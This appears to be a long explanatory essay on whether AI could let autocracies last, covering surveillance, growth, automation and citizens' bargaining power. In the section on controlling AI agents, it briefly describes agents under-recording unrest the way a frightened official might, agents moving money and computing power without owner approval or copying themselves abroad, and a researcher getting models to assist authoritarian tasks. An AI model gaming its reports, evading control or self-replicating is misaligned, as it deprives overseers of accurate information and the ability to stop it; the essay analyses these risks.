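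An AI system that looks for dissidents will flag many harmless people even if it is fairly accurate, because dissidents are rare. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 percent of a city of a million people are active dissidents, and that the system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 dissidents and 49,500 other people. If better AI reduced the share wrongly flagged to 0.5 percent, that second number would fall to 4,950. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false alarms because missing a real threat is worse for them. But each false alarm can create a grievance, so Roberts worries that more accurate surveillance would provoke less backlash and last longer.

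In June 2026, Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including the Xinjiang platform. They found gaps in oversight in both democracies and autocracies, and identified systems that record traits such as ethnicity, which makes it easy to single out a minority. They also found that security agencies running centralised systems often face no formal oversight, while agencies and companies in fragmented systems can escape scrutiny by blaming one another.

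Local governments have also adopted language models for more ordinary work. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's model to draft documents and route residents' complaints. The district reported that the share of complaints reaching the right office rose from 70 to 95 percent. If accurate, this is a real improvement in services and could earn some legitimacy.

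AI surveillance may do less to solve the autocrat's information problem. An official who receives a complaint can still keep it from superiors. Models that avoid sensitive subjects could also omit bad news when they summarise reports. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Nobody has yet measured how often such failures occur inside the government.

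It is also unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and is unsure whether AI has reduced the cost much since then. Pan points out that AI also generates far more text for the censors to read.

### Can a regime control its AI agents?

Every dictator depends on people who may disobey. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in an essay Truex quotes that AI could free autocracies from this dependence, because machines would carry out orders that humans find too cruel. Some models refuse, but Truex reports that the political scientist Andy Hall eventually got every kind of model he tested to help with authoritarian tasks.

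AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could bring back the problem of disobedience. An agent told to minimise recorded unrest might record less of it, as a frightened official would. A ruler who can't check the agent's work has gained little, and he also has to trust whoever trains and maintains it. For most autocracies that means a foreign supplier, and Pan notes that Chinese or American companies could cut off their access.

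In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of all states, and that authoritarian ones are "just as vulnerable" as democracies. Some agents already run on decentralised networks and can move money and computing power without a human owner's approval. Laws work by threatening people with punishment, which does not deter a program. As governments depend more on such systems, they become harder to switch off.

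Veitch is convincing about the limits of law, but an autocrat can seize a data centre or imprison its engineers without asking a court. That advantage would shrink if AI agents could copy themselves to computers abroad, or if the police and the ministries could no longer function without them. A cautious ruler might therefore keep humans in important posts and use less capable AI than he could, giving up some of the control the technology offers.

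In *AI-tocracy dynamics*, Gomes (2026) models a government that invests in digital surveillance to keep power, which also produces data that help AI to advance. When surveillance extracts data well, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI, much as Beraja and colleagues describe. When it extracts data badly, deeper authoritarianism is accompanied by a decline in AI, output and welfare. These are numerical results from an assumed economy, not estimates for China. A real regime could be in both situations at once, with excellent data from its cameras and poor data from citizens and officials who are afraid to speak.

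## Can an autocracy keep delivering growth?

Surveillance can help a ruler stay in power, but the argument that AI-enabled autocracy can last also depends on its third premise, that an autocracy can keep delivering growth. China has done so for more than four decades. We need to look at the record of many countries to judge whether China can continue and whether other autocracies could do the same.

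### Democracy and income

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a country that democratises is about 20 percent richer 25 years later than it would have been as an autocracy. The study covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who both worked on it, were among the economists who had earlier found that income has no effect on democracy.

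Autocracies tend to fall during economic crises, so new democracies usually start with a depressed economy. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute that slump to democracy. The economists therefore controlled for each country's GDP in earlier years, along with country fixed effects. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years and pull ahead only gradually. As a further check, the economists used regional waves of democratisation as an instrument, because a country is more likely to democratise when similar neighbours do. The estimated gain was about 25 percent. Democracies seem to grow faster partly because they invest more and provide more schooling and health care, though the evidence for these causes is weaker.

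The size of the gain from democracy is uncertain. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reproduces the main long-run estimate as 21 percent, with a standard error of 7, so the true figure could plausibly be between 7 and 36 percent. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected a statistical bias in the method and found a substantially larger effect. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of only 10 percent. Doucette (2025), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, warns that studies following countries over time can reliably detect only very strong effects.

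Even a 20 percent gain from democracy over 25 years adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, and a 10 percent gain adds about 0.4. People in an autocracy that grows by 4 percent a year cannot see that they might have had 4.7 percent under a democracy. An autocracy can therefore grow more slowly than a democracy would have and still deliver enough to satisfy its citizens.

Partial openings may be worse for growth than either full autocracy or full democracy. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) applies the same method to about 170 countries up to 2024, but separates out hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features. In the preferred estimate, autocracies end up about 18 percent richer than hybrids (standard error 9 points) and democracies about 24 percent richer (standard error 10 points). The difference between autocracies and democracies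 could easily be chance.

Campos and colleagues also found that countries that left full autocracy became poorer on average unless they reached full democracy within five years. They acknowledge that grouping countries by whether they later became full democracies may bias this comparison. If the pattern is real, a ruler who cares about growth has a reason to avoid partial democratisation.

Countries also seem to lose income when they move from democracy to autocracy. In *Democracy in Decline*, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025) studied democratic breakdowns between 1999 and 2023 and found an average loss of about 1.5 percent of income per head, rising to between 4 and 6 percent after two decades. The loss came mainly from the end of free and fair elections, while weaker courts and restrictions on speech mattered much less. Cuts to education and social support may explain part of the loss.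 These losses are too small to bring down a government by themselves.

### Why leaders matter more in autocracies

Average growth rates hide wide variation among autocracies. Maya Tudor, a political scientist at Oxford, reports that autocracies have been over-represented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. They have more sudden accelerations and more collapses than democracies. Autocracies run by well-organised parties do best. Tudor points out that the Chinese Communist Party's unity helped it produce rapid growth, but had earlier helped it carry out the Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine.

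An autocrat with few constraints can push through good policies quickly, but nobody can stop him from pushing through bad ones. In a 2005 study, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested how much individual rulers matter by looking at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Such deaths have little to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Jones and Olken found large changes in growth in autocracies but detected none in democracies.

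Parties and other institutions can limit the damage a bad ruler does. *Divergence of Modernization* (Park, 2025) cites work by Christopher Blattman and colleagues showing that institutionalised autocracies have more stable growth than personal ones. Xi Jinping has moved China closer to personal autocracy by removing the presidential term limit and weakening his rivals.

To last, an autocracy also needs several successions that each produce a capable leader. Suppose, for illustration, that each new leader has an 80 percent chance of keeping the economy growing well. The chance that four in a row succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Democracies choose bad leaders too, but their voters can remove them before the damage grows.

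### Growth on paper

Official statistics probably overstate growth in autocracies. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported growth with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images. The lights get brighter as economic activity rises, and a statistics office can't easily fake them. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary.

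Martinez found that when the same increase in night-time light goes with 2 percent reported growth in democracies, it goes with roughly 2.7 percent in autocracies. The extra 0.7 points are probably exaggeration, which would mean that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The gap remained after he controlled for many characteristics, including economic structure, which could matter if autocracies had more activity that gives off little light. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks.

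An economy that officially grows by 5 percent a year for 20 years becomes 2.65 times as large. If the official rate overstates true growth by 35 percent, the true rate is 3.7 percent and the economy only about doubles. The 35 percent figure is an average and may not apply to China, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that take every government's statistics at face value. It also suggests that studies based on official GDP understate how much democracy helps growth.

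False economic figures can support performance legitimacy only for a while, because people know what they earn. A government can more easily mislead a shopkeeper about the national economy than about her own sales.

### Health and schooling

A government can also win acceptance by keeping people healthy and educating their children. Democracies do better on average at this too. In one set of countries that Tudor cites, covering 1962 to 2002, democracy was associated with 17 fewer infant deaths per thousand births. Other research on mothers in sub-Saharan Africa found that their babies were less likely to die after a multiparty election brought in a new leader, while elections that kept the incumbent made no difference.

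Tudor finds no democratic advantage in child malnutrition or immunisation. Democracies provide more years of schooling but not consistently better schooling, perhaps because parents can more easily see whether a school is open than whether it teaches well.

Cuba is the best-known exception. It trains many doctors, provides free health care and reports a lower infant mortality rate than the United States. Its success is probably real but exaggerated. Cuba records an unusually high ratio of late fetal deaths to deaths just after birth, which suggests that officials record some infant deaths as fetal deaths. An autocracy can thus do well on public services, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking its reported results as they have checking its growth figures.

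### When a ruler holds back growth

Some autocrats may slow development deliberately. Park's model explains why. The ruler divides tax revenue between his own spending and state capacity, which includes infrastructure, administration and the legal system. Greater capacity raises the wages of skilled workers, so parents pay for more schooling. Schooling makes their children more productive, but it also leads some of them to value democracy for its own sake. In simplified notation,

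e = a√I

D = s + c·e²

where I is state capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, e is the schooling that parents choose, and D is the share of young people who value democracy for its own sake. The constant a measures how strongly schooling responds to capacity, s is the share who would hold these values without schooling, and c is the effect of schooling on them.

Combining the equations gives D = s + ca²I, so the democratic-minded share rises linearly with state capacity. Tax revenue does too, because the state taxes skilled work. Each investment in capacity therefore increases both the ruler's revenue and the number of potential protesters. With the values Park uses in one illustration (a = 0.9, s = 0.1, c = 0.5), D rises from 10 percent at zero capacity to about 50 percent at full capacity, and the regime's chance of surviving each generation falls from 76 to 60 percent.

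The ruler invests heavily in capacity at first, when few people would join a protest. He invests less as the risk of protest grows, and the country may get stuck at a middling level of development. But if capacity is cheap enough to build, he keeps investing despite the risk.

Park then adds performance legitimacy by assuming that citizens are less willing to protest if the autocracy invests at least as much as a democracy would. In a poor country, the ruler easily exceeds that standard. As the country develops, he matches it only to keep his legitimacy. Eventually, matching it costs too much and produces too many educated opponents, so he stops. This resembles Huntington's performance dilemma, except that the ruler anticipates it and chooses stagnation.

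Park found that in autocracies that later democratised, growth was slower where secondary school enrolment was higher, but he found no such pattern for primary enrolment. However, he selected these countries because they later democratised, and he presents the result as a pattern, not a causal estimate. He also gives the examples of Cuba, which barred professionals from self-employment, and Iran, which expanded its universities but kept the state dominant in the economy.

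China fits the model poorly so far. It has greatly expanded its universities since the late 1990s, yet list experiments suggest that graduates support the regime at least as much as other people do. A ruler who can control how education affects people's values has less reason to limit education.

AI might remove the dilemma by doing skilled work that would otherwise require educated citizens. In Park's equations, if AI did this work and parents stopped paying for schooling, D would stay at 10 percent no matter how much capacity the state built. The regime's chance of survival would stay at 76 percent, and the ruler could invest without creating new opponents. AI could also make state capacity cheaper to build.

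China already has a huge educated population, and cutting back schooling would deprive families of the way they hope to get ahead. Unless work is fully automated, firms also need people who can direct AI systems and notice their mistakes. Democracies would have AI too, which would raise the standard the autocracy has to match.

### Could AI make central planning work?

Some people expect AI to give autocracies an economic advantage by making central planning efficient. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that big data would make the planned economy more important over the next three decades. Soviet planners set output targets for a vast economy using paper reports and little computing power. An AI system could track every sale, delivery and stockroom, and adjust its plans hourly.

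In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib reply that collecting information is different from drawing it out. They grant that computers can combine far more data than a Soviet planner could. But much of the knowledge an economy depends on is tacit, as Hayek argued in 1945. A nurse may not know how much extra pay would persuade her to move to another city until a hospital there offers her a job. On Goldstein and Salib's reading, Hayek went further in 1968 and argued that some of this information does not exist until people face real prices and choose, so no database could contain the nurse's answer before she had the offer.

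A planner could respond by having an AI system predict the nurse's choice from the behaviour of millions of similar people. These predictions could become very good for familiar products and jobs, but they would be weaker for new ones, which matter most for long-run growth. The planner could instead experiment by making the nurse real offers at varying prices, but that would recreate much of a market.

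Goldstein and Salib add that if markets worked perfectly, even a planner who knew everything could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Real markets have monopolies and pollution, so AI could still help a government correct these problems. This supports using AI to improve regulation, which democracies can do too.

Even so, autocracies don't have to grow slowly, because they can have markets. China began its long boom by relying on markets more. The danger is that its leaders could come to believe that AI lets them do without markets.

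### China's AI economy

By late 2026 China's best AI models were some months behind the leading American ones, and AI was spreading quickly through its economy. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), the core AI industry had over 6,200 companies and was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $179 billion, in 2025. That is equivalent to a little under 1 percent of GDP. More than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI.

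The government's "AI Plus" initiative, which it set out in detail in August 2025, aims to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government. One target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90 percent penetration by 2030.

These figures measure adoption, and a factory that has installed AI may not produce more than before. There is still no reliable estimate of how much AI has added to China's national productivity. The claim that AI will keep Chinese growth high therefore rests on expectations, even though the technology is improving fast.

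The effect on jobs is almost as unclear. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in China's cities, excluding students, reached 18.9 percent in August 2026, matching the highest rate under the current method of measurement (Cheng, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026). By October it had fallen to 17.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for those aged 30 to 59 (TMTPost, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026).

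The statistics bureau blamed the August rise on new graduates looking for work. Youth unemployment was also above 20 percent in mid-2023, measured by an older method, before most firms had adopted generative AI. Weak demand and the property slump are therefore at least as likely as AI to be the main causes.

AI could still be making youth unemployment worse. Firms that use it for junior work may hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone, which would raise the youth rate while the rate for older workers stayed flat. The official figures fit this pattern, but an ordinary slump could also produce it. The unemployment rate also leaves out graduates who take insecure work, and Asia Society puts the number of people in precarious gig jobs at more than 200 million. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare hiring in similar firms that adopted it at different times.

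### Growth with fewer jobs

Faster growth could weaken performance legitimacy if it came with widespread job losses. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises output by 7 percent in a year. Of every 100 workers, 90 get a 3 percent pay rise, while the other 10 lose their jobs and find work at half their former pay. Total pay falls by 2.3 percent (0.90 × 1.03 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.977), so the gains go to the owners of firms and to the state. Official growth would be high, but many households would have reason to be angry.

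Since support for the Party depends heavily on people's own incomes, those who lose out might turn against it. They would also know whom to blame, because the government promotes AI. Parents who spent heavily on their children's education might share the anger. Some Chinese already call jobless graduates "rotten tail children", after the apartment blocks that bankrupt developers left unfinished.

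Chinese officials and scholars discuss this danger openly. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, on the "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialisation in Britain when output rose but wages barely did. Wang thinks such pauses are temporary and come from how people organise production around a technology. Wang recommends sharing the gains. The economist Cai Fang called AI's effect on jobs highly uncertain and said the government should prepare for it early.

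On 10 October 2026 Li Zhong, a vice minister, announced an initiative to protect employment as AI spreads (Xinhua, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Guidelines followed on 23 October. The government wants firms to use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to introduce it more carefully in industries that employ many people. It encourages companies to warn staff before large deployments and help them move to new roles. It also promises retraining, full payment of unemployment insurance to those who qualify, and an early warning system for employment risks.

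These measures are recent, and firms are only encouraged to give advance warning. The measures also conflict with AI Plus, since a factory that delays automation to keep its workers gives up some of the productivity the government wants. Local officials may have to choose between adopting AI quickly and avoiding lay-offs.

If the government compensated the losers, it could keep both the growth and their goodwill. In the invented example, output rises by far more than the compensation would cost. But China's welfare system is thin, and Xi has said he is wary of "welfarism". When the government required all businesses to contribute to workers' benefits from September 2025, people feared that small firms would close or lay off staff. If AI displaces many workers, the Party will probably have to give them more income as an entitlement, in place of the exams and the scarce jobs and promotions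 it has used to tie people to the system.

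## If AI replaces workers: citizens' bargaining power and regime type

A government can compensate people who lose their jobs to AI and so keep their goodwill. But those people have lost the power to strike, and a state that no longer needs their work or taxes has less reason to compensate them. Widespread automation could therefore weaken citizens' influence over any government, including a democratic one.

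### Why elites concede democracy

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who governed most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who used it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did this to prevent revolution. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The elite would rather keep power, because a poor majority would vote for higher taxes on the rich.
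2. From time to time, a war or an economic crisis gives the poor a chance to revolt, which could cost the elite everything.
3. The elite can promise to share their wealth, but the danger will pass, and they could then break the promise.
4. The poor know this, so the promise does not satisfy them.
5. If the poor get the vote, they can set taxes themselves and don't have to rely on a promise. The elite therefore concede it.

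Suppose the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, and a frightened elite offers them 20 units of income a year. The poor expect to receive the money only in years when they can threaten revolt, so the offer is worth an average of 2 units a year to them. With the vote, they could take the 20 units every year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) highlighted this commitment problem in explaining the Nobel prize in economics that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

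If the poor could threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, the same promise would be worth 18 a year, and they might accept it. So a well-organised working class can make democracy less likely. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, but its rulers responded with a welfare state and delayed full democracy until 1919. For the same reason, rulers' promises would become less believable if AI made revolts rare, though if it made revolts impossible, rulers would not need to offer promises or democracy at all.

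Britain fits the theory well. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes grew from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider three other explanations. Enlightenment ideas may have changed the elite's values, but those ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden democratised. British politicians may have wanted the new voters' support, but the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. The middle class may have wanted allies against the aristocracy, but most of its representatives feared that workers would tax them too. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably played some part. (The Acemoglu and Robinson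 (2018) correction to the paper is a reason to trust its general logic more than the model's exact conditions.)

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites extended the vote, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This objection is weak, since workers frightened the elite with strikes and crowds more than with guns. He puts more weight on war, arguing that rulers needed soldiers and taxes and offered the vote in return. Most European countries did introduce universal suffrage around the time of a major war. But Sweden stayed out of the First World War, and its Conservatives still gave way on suffrage in November 1918, after an economic crisis and mass protests, with revolutions under way in Russia and Germany. Fear of revolt explains that better than a need for soldiers.

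### When repression becomes cheap

The elite can also respond to unrest with force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite concedes democracy when repression costs too much and nobody believes its promises.

An invented example shows how automation could change the elite's decision. Suppose the elite keep 60 of every 100 units of national income under autocracy and 40 under democracy, and citizens are about to revolt. If repression means shooting strikers and leaving factories idle, it might destroy 40 percent of the elite's income. That would leave them with 36 units (60 × 0.6), less than they would keep under democracy, so they would concede democracy.

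Now suppose that machines run the factories and do much of the policing, so that repression destroys only 5 percent of the elite's income. The elite would repress, because it would keep 57 of its 60, more than the 40 it would have after conceding. With these numbers, it represses whenever the loss is below a third (1 − 40/60).

Automation could make repression easier in two ways. Production would continue during a strike, and rulers would depend less on soldiers. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni argue that elites who build a strong army must either make enough concessions to keep it obedient or risk it turning on them. Rulers would not have to share wealth with armed machines, but the people who controlled the machines might demand a share.

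Democracy could also become more expensive for the elite. If AI made incomes much more unequal, voters would probably want more redistribution. If an elite with an income of 60 kept 20 under democracy instead of 40, it would choose repression even if that destroyed 60 percent of its income, because it would still keep 24.

Partial liberalisation may not be a workable option for rulers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression*, small concessions can look like weakness and encourage more radical demands, so the elite must choose between repression and full democracy. If so, easier repression would not make partial liberalisation more attractive.

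The example treats the elite as one person and assumes that repression always works. Real elites are divided, and a crackdown can fail, as the Shah of Iran's did in 1978. A ruler who thought a crackdown had only a 60 percent chance of success, and expected to lose everything if it failed, would expect a payoff of about 34 from repression instead of 57, and would concede.

### A period between industrialisation and automation

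Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that democracy may be confined to the period between industrialisation and widespread automation. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred.

Garfinkel builds on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain why. Before industrialisation, elites had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide up a great estate and go on farming it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also needed educated workers, so they benefited from public schools. Ordinary people also became more dangerous to ignore, because they lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could disrupt long supply chains.

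Automation could reverse most of these changes. If machines did the work and suppressed protests, elites would risk little by refusing to share power. They would also have more to fear from voters, many of whom would live on welfare payments and could vote to raise them. Spending on schools and health would no longer make elites richer.

Garfinkel admits that this account leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases. India, for example, adopted universal suffrage when most of its people were farmers. And two centuries of democracy are too short a record to show whether democracy depends on industrial work or only spread at the same time.

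Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion more systematically. He reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, then asked whether AI would remove each cause. The table lists five ways he thinks AI could favour autocracy and separates the historical evidence behind them from his forecasts.

| How AI could favour autocracy | Historical evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| States need fewer citizens as soldiers and skilled workers | Many countries extended the vote around major wars, and education has raised growth | Drones and AI will do much of this work |
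| Autocrats process information and make decisions better | Soviet planners could not handle enough information | AI will remove this weakness |
| The least scrupulous gain the most | Almost none | Autocracies will use autonomous weapons with fewer reservations |
| Military AI protects rulers from coups and revolts | Rulers have depended on people who could refuse to fight | Machines will make repression cheaper and more reliable |
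| Inequality rises, so elites resist democracy | Democracy has often come with development and greater equality | AI will concentrate wealth |

Historical evidence supports the claim that citizens gained influence by serving in armies and working in factories, though scholars dispute how much. It doesn't show how far AI will replace soldiers and workers. There is already evidence against the claim about information, because AI censorship works less well where people have learned to keep quiet. Von Knebel himself cites research that found AI had no effect on inequality between occupations and may have reduced it within them.

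### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to companies as well as states. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, through votes or unrest. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes therefore has reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts.

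Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom of each company upwards. Firms would first stop hiring juniors, then lay off existing staff, and finally replace managers. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and spending on people would no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They think it could be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and someone has to pump it, while AI keeps improving and could eventually do that work too.

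Some people reply that customers will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want them, but nobody powerful would have a reason to pay for the school. This answer assumes that parents have lost both their income and their political influence. If they had a share in the profits of AI, they could pay for the school themselves, and if they still had votes, they could make the government pay.

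Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that economic dependence creates social ties. A feudal lord treated peasants harshly, but he lived among them, relied on his steward and blacksmith, and owed them protection. A family that owned enough robots could produce its own food, clothing and buildings and hardly deal with anyone else. It might also pay little tax, because it would buy and sell so little. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

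### Could AI weaken rulers instead?

All of these arguments assume that the state, or the elite behind it, controls the most powerful AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) also considers the opposite danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at all kinds of decision-making. The paper uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" in which state and society are about equally strong.

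AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If officials used it to monitor everyone and enforce every rule, the state could become despotic. If companies, criminals and private citizens gained more from it than officials did, people might stop relying on the state or obeying it.

A weak state could also endanger an autocrat. Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons may become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. Goldstein and Salib argue that if technology makes powerful weapons cheap, leaders may have more to fear from their citizens than they do now, and would again have a reason to share power. But frightened rulers might also tighten surveillance, and the most dangerous groups might not want democracy.

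### How far automation has gone

By late 2026, automation had gone furthest in software. Drago and Laine reported in April 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Every country still needs its workers. Unemployment is low among people aged 30 to 59 in Chinese cities and at a record low in Russia, where the army still pays large bonuses to recruits. No government has an army or police force that could operate without people.

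Low unemployment suggests that workers' bargaining power has not suffered the collapse that Garfinkel, von Knebel, and Drago and Laine fear. But it does not prove that workers are as powerful as before, because they may be accepting lower pay to keep their jobs.

Organisations are also slow to put AI's abilities to use in daily work. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used an AI system to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up. An autocracy with poorly run ministries would have the same trouble no matter how good its models were.

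### Regimes that can deliver and regimes that must

A regime that must deliver prosperity will lose power if it stops. Full automation could remove that need, and the regime would then keep delivering only for as long as its rulers chose.

Suppose national output is 100, of which citizens receive 40 and the elite 60. Doubling citizens' income to 80 would leave the elite with 20. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 and does nearly all the work, so that all the income goes first to the elite. They could buy citizens' consent with the same 80, or 8 percent of their income, and keep 920.

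Whether they would pay depends on what repression costs. If repression destroyed 5 percent of their income, they would lose 50, so giving citizens the 40 they had before would be cheaper than repression, but giving them 80 would be more expensive. If repression cost only 3 units, as in the earlier example (5 percent of 60), it would be far cheaper than either payment. With automated factories that no strike could stop, the cost of repression might not grow with the economy.

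The government would probably also have to provide more to keep citizens' consent. People who lived well on 40 units of output when the total was 100 might feel cheated if they still received 40 when it was 1,000, and expectations tend to rise to match whatever a government provides.

Two oil states show how differently rulers can behave when they don't depend on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

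Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers decide how much to share by judging the threats to their power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. If the threat of revolt made Oman's government generous, AI that removed that threat would make such generosity less likely.

Some rulers might still choose to be generous because they believed it was right, wanted to be admired or distrusted the machines that guarded them. Generosity could also be cheap insurance. In the example, giving citizens 40 costs the elite 4 percent of its income, which would be worth paying if it reduced the chance of losing that year's entire income by more than 4 percentage points. A ruler who also feared losing all future income, or his life, would pay it for a much smaller reduction. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that kept paying for services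 in this way, as the Gulf states do, could be the most stable of all, because they would have popular support as well as control.

Citizens of such a state might sincerely believe that the ruler had earned the right to rule, but the regime would not depend on this performance legitimacy. The ruler could cut the payments without losing power, and citizens who changed their minds could do little in response. AI could therefore help an autocracy last without the argument needing its first premise, that enough people accept a regime that delivers.

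### The danger to existing democracies

If repression destroyed less income, the elite would also be more tempted to overthrow a democracy. In the example, they have 40 under democracy. If seizing and holding power destroyed 40 percent of their income, they would end up with 36, less than under democracy. If it destroyed only 5 percent, they would end up with 57. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups in the same way as transitions to democracy. Voters may offer the elite lower taxes, but they can raise them again once the threat of a coup passes.

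Democracies could also weaken without a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* describes a "captured democracy", in which elections continue but an elite uses its money and organisation to get the economic institutions it wants. The owners of the leading AI companies would be well placed to do this if the government relied on them for revenue.

Democratic governments rely heavily on taxing employment. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that these taxes supplied about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. If many people lost their jobs, revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Governments could tax capital instead, but its owners might move it abroad. Mass unemployment has also turned voters against democracy before, as in Germany, where unemployment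 was just over 30 percent in 1933, when Hitler took power.

### Why citizens might keep their influence

Goldstein and Salib think pessimists underestimate democratic institutions. If AI displaced most workers, most voters would want redistribution, and politicians would have to win their votes. The redistributed money would also keep ordinary people important as customers, so companies would still have a reason to make what people wanted.

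They base part of this on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by how many supporters the leader needs. A leader with $1 billion to spend who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. If she needs 10 million, she can give each only $100, so she will win more support by building hospitals and roads. Automation would not change this as long as she still had to win elections.

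The same theory is discouraging for people in autocracies. An autocrat needs few supporters and can pay them directly, so AI revenue would probably go to generals and party officials first. Goldstein and Salib's argument is mainly a reason to expect countries that are already democratic when automation arrives to stay democratic.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison between AI and oil. Unlike a Gulf monarchy, a state whose citizens owned the AI systems would need them to pay taxes on the profits, which they could threaten to withhold. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or break it up. This is a good reply for a country with private ownership and free elections, but it is much less reassuring where the ruler owns the data centres, or where a company controls the systems the police and army rely on.

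Rich people would still need protection from the ruler and from one another. A billionaire whose factories the ruler could seize would want independent courts, even if she employed nobody. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that England's Parliament served in the seventeenth century as a commitment to low taxes, but few English people could vote for it. So the elite's need for protection is a reason to expect some liberalisation under an automated autocracy, such as more reliable courts for property owners, but not votes for everyone.

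Ideology and habit could matter too. British women won the vote without posing a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mainly to changed attitudes, and point out that giving women the vote had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor. Values may matter most when the elite lose little by making a concession. If AI made a country ten times richer, the elite might share some of their wealth simply because they thought it was right. Carvalho doubts this because he expects elites who live apart from everyone else to lose their sense of shared identity. Habit can also help an autocrat, since people who have never chosen their rulers may not expect to.

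The argument also fails if people remain valuable as workers. Goldstein and Salib point out that customers may prefer a human nurse or musician, and would have more money to spend on one. Even if AI could do every job better, there might not be enough computing power for it to do them all. A firm might pay a person to keep its accounts because it could earn more by using its AI systems to design drugs. But wages would fall if computing power became abundant, or if AI systems and people competed for the same land and energy.

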